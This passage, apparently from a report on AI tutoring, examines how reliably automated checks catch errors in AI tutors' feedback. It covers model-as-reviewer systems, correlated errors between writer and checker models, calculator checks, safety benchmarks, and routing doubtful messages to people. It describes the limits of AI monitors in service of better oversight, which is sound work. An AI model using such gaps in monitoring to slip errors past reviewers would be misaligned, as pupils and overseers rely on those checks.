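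Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often such agreement misleads. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of the results, at least four-fifths of its attempts agreed, and in 48% of those cases the agreed answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often but was right about as often. The questions were very hard for both models, and an agreed answer would be right far more often on ordinary school questions. The remedy Kalai and colleagues tried, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ, has the same weakness.

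### A second model as reviewer

Essay feedback has no single final answer that can be checked by majority vote, so an automatic check has to cover the whole message. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, earlier called "Dean of LLM Tutors", in which one model writes feedback and another reviews it before the student sees it. The system then delivers the feedback, selects the best of several versions or requests a new one.

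The reviewing model applies 16 criteria. Six concern content, such as whether the feedback is specific, clear and tied to the goals of the task. Seven record what kind of help the feedback gives, such as advice on the next step. The last three cover hallucination, a term the researchers use more broadly than it is used here. They apply it to feedback that misreads the task or the student's work, contradicts itself, or conflicts with known facts.

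The researchers tested automatic reviewers using 200 pieces of feedback that eight models had written on university computing assignments. To protect students' privacy, a model had written the assignments in imitation of real coursework. Three researchers labelled the feedback, and half of it served as the test set. The best reviewer, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 100 of the labelled examples, matched the human labels 79.8% of the time across all 16 criteria. The human labellers had agreed with one another about as often in a trial round.

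It did worse on hallucinations. The published accuracy and agreement scores fit only one set of counts, which the table gives. Of the 300 yes-or-no labels from humans, 62 marked a hallucination.

| Reviewer | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, given only the criteria | 5 of 62 | 1 of 238 | 81% |
| o3-pro, also given examples | 20 of 62 | 0 of 238 | 86% |
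| GPT-4.1, trained on human labels | 25 of 62 | 19 of 238 | 81% |

A program that never flagged anything would be 79% accurate, so a seller's claim of 81% accuracy is almost no evidence that a checker works. Even the trained reviewer missed 60% of the hallucinations. o3-pro missed two-thirds, even though it had an advantage because the human labellers could look at its verdicts, and those of the related model o3, while choosing their own labels. Both models date from the first half of 2025, and a current one would probably catch more.

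Qian and colleagues then used the trained reviewer to compare ten models as tutors. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, did worst. The reviewer flagged hallucinations in 19.5% of its feedback, compared with 1% for GPT-4.1 and 0.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reviewer that misses this much will tend to make tutors look safer than they are. GPT-4.1's score is particularly doubtful because the reviewer was a version of the same model.

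### Rating replies to a pupil's mistake

*Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which more than 50 teams tested how well software can judge tutoring. The organisers collected replies to pupils' maths mistakes from seven language models and human tutors. They rated each reply good, partly good or bad on four qualities: whether it recognised the mistake, showed where it was, gave useful guidance and made the next step clear. The teams' software had to predict the ratings of 1,547 replies.

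The most accurate entry matched the human rating of whether a reply recognised the mistake 88% of the time, compared with 74% for calling every reply good. For whether the reply showed where the mistake was, the figures were 77% and 58%. The main measure, macro F1, gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones. The best macro F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, were 72 for recognising the mistake, 60 for locating it and 58 for guidance.

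Much of the difficulty came from the middle rating, "partly good". When the organisers merged it with "good", the best scores rose to 92 for recognising the mistake and 84 for locating it. Software could therefore pick out most replies that missed the mistake altogether, but it was poor at telling a vague reply from a clear one. It was much better at a side task, identifying which of nine tutors had written a reply (best score 97), so a tutor's style is evidently easier to detect than the quality of its help.

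Every dialogue in the competition contained a mistake by the pupil, so a high score would not show that software can catch a tutor rejecting correct work. The four qualities also do not directly cover whether the rest of the reply is true.

### Errors that writer and checker share

The main objection to having one model check another is that both may believe the same false thing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

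Both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts on its own, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. Suppose the writing model accepts 10% of false claims and the checking model accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both accept 0.5%, so the checker misses one in twenty of the writer's errors. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 between models' answers. If the errors are correlated at that level, both models accept 2.1% of false claims, and the checker misses more than one in five of the writer's errors. In the formula for lasting false beliefs, r drops from 95% to 79%, and about four times as many errors reach pupils.

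These correlations come from 15 openly available models judging fixed claims. When a model checks another's writing, the correlation may be higher.

Buying the checker from a different company seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues used readings of models' internal activity to compare pairs from the same model family with pairs from different families. With one method of reading, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a company would learn more by testing a pair on its own material than by comparing brands.

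Better models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models. When one model marked another's answers, it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company.

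Adding more checkers has the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even a hundred models would be equivalent to fewer than three. The majority was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model. Independent voters of the same ability would have been right about 94% of the time. People also disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

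In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 67 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, attempted 330 maths problems. All 67 got the same 17 wrong, so no vote among them could score above 95%. The answer key may be wrong for a few of those 17, and it is worth checking whenever every leading model's answer differs from it.

A company can find some of the errors two models share, without knowing the right answers, by asking both models about a claim and its opposite. If both accept "1/8 is bigger than 1/4" and also accept "1/8 is smaller than 1/4", they share at least one error. The test misses a shared error when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, as they would if they shared a real misconception about fractions.

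### Calculators, code and algebra

Calculators, short programs and computer algebra systems are not prone to the same errors as a language model, because they follow exact rules instead of predicting text. If a tutor writes that (x + 3)² = x² + 9, an algebra system can expand the left side, subtract the right and find a difference of 6x. It can also compare one line of a solution with the next. If the tutor goes from x² = 9 to x = 3, the software will find that x = −3 is missing, however confidently the tutor explained the step.

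Automatic checks catch errors that any panel of models would miss. In one of Chen's tests, every model failed the same 7.9% of coding tasks, and only running the code revealed the failures.

But an exact check can only test what has been stated in exact form. If a tutor simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, a calculator can confirm the answer but can't check the method. A program could catch the faulty method by trying it on another fraction, but the rule must first be identified in the tutor's prose, and automatic systems usually use a language model for that.

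Word problems have the same weak point. Suppose Ana has 12 stickers, 3 more than Ben, and a pupil asks how many Ben has. If a model adds because the problem contains the word "more", it will send 12 + 3 to the calculator, which correctly returns 15. Ben has 9, so the pupil learns a wrong answer even though the arithmetic passed the check.

Calculation cannot check the tale of Fractus, the cause of a pupil's mistake, or whether the pupil needs another question or an explanation. Searching an approved textbook can check some of the facts. The company needs a model or a person to check the rest. Both can make mistakes, so it makes sense to check whatever it can by calculation first and leave less for them to do.

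### Whether child-safety tests cover accuracy

A chatbot tested for child safety may not have been tested for accuracy, though a school might assume it has. Egal and Taskin (2026) collected the category definitions of 17 safety filters, policies and benchmarks in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* to see whether any covered a child who reveals abuse. Their list also shows which ones cover accuracy.

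Few safety benchmarks test for false content. Among those designed around children, KORA has the clearest category, for output that presents "inaccurate, unverifiable, or fabricated content as true or authoritative". SproutBench has a misinformation category, but it also covers grooming and ideological bias. MinorBench's six categories are danger, sexual content, profanity, hate, self-harm and substance use, so a chatbot could pass it while teaching every child a faulty maths method.

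The general filters that companies run on live messages are even narrower. Meta's Llama Guard covers false statements that damage a living person's reputation and false information about elections, but it has no category for mathematical errors, such as false statements about fractions. OpenAI's moderation tool and Microsoft's Azure filter have no category for accuracy.

Even KORA's category score does not show how often a tutor errs in the subjects a school teaches. The school would need to see the questions behind the score and check whether they cover invalid methods as well as invented facts.

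### Sending only the doubtful items to a person

Even if software cannot replace reviewers, it may help them decide where to look. Researchers have mostly tried this in marking. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes earlier systems that compute a confidence score for each mark and pass the answer to a human marker if the score falls below a threshold. The systems' designers chose the threshold using answers that people had already marked.

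In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) built a grading system on a language model that accepts some of its own marks and leaves the rest to teachers, whose corrections then serve as further training. In tests on three sets of short answers, one of them from science pupils in grades 3 to 6, the system accepted 35% to 65% of its marks. The accepted marks agreed with human marks much better than the rejected ones would have, and at a level the researchers consider equal to an expert's.

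The model's own confidence was useless at first, because it was close to 99% even for wrong marks. The researchers corrected it with temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores for the possible marks by the same number, T, before converting them into probabilities. They chose the T that brought confidence closest to accuracy on answers that people had marked. Scaling changes the confidence but not which mark has the highest probability. For example, with two possible marks and T = 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91%.

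*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) states the aim that 80% of the marks given with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. A system that sends doubtful items to people needs this property, called calibration, to set a sensible threshold. But the confidence scores also have to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. A model that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reviewer choose which answers to read.

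Automatic checks also have to stay reliable on new material. Gorbett and colleagues trained software to pick out the false claims among those that two models had both accepted. Given one false claim and one true one, it ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claim, but only about 65% of the time on new kinds. Guessing would score 50% in either case. A school that starts a new topic should therefore have people read more of the messages at first, then send out a larger share unread as evidence accumulates that the checks work on that topic.

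Error rates are harder to measure in tutoring than in marking because errors are rarer. A random sample of 300 messages with no errors is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, but a company that wants no more than one error per 1,000 messages sent without human review would need an error-free sample of about 3,000 of them. Without such samples, confident mistakes reach pupils undetected.

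Marking can also wait until a teacher is free, but a pupil in the middle of a problem needs a reply right away. An AI tutor that holds back a doubtful message therefore has to send something else, and the safest choice is a hint that a person has already checked.
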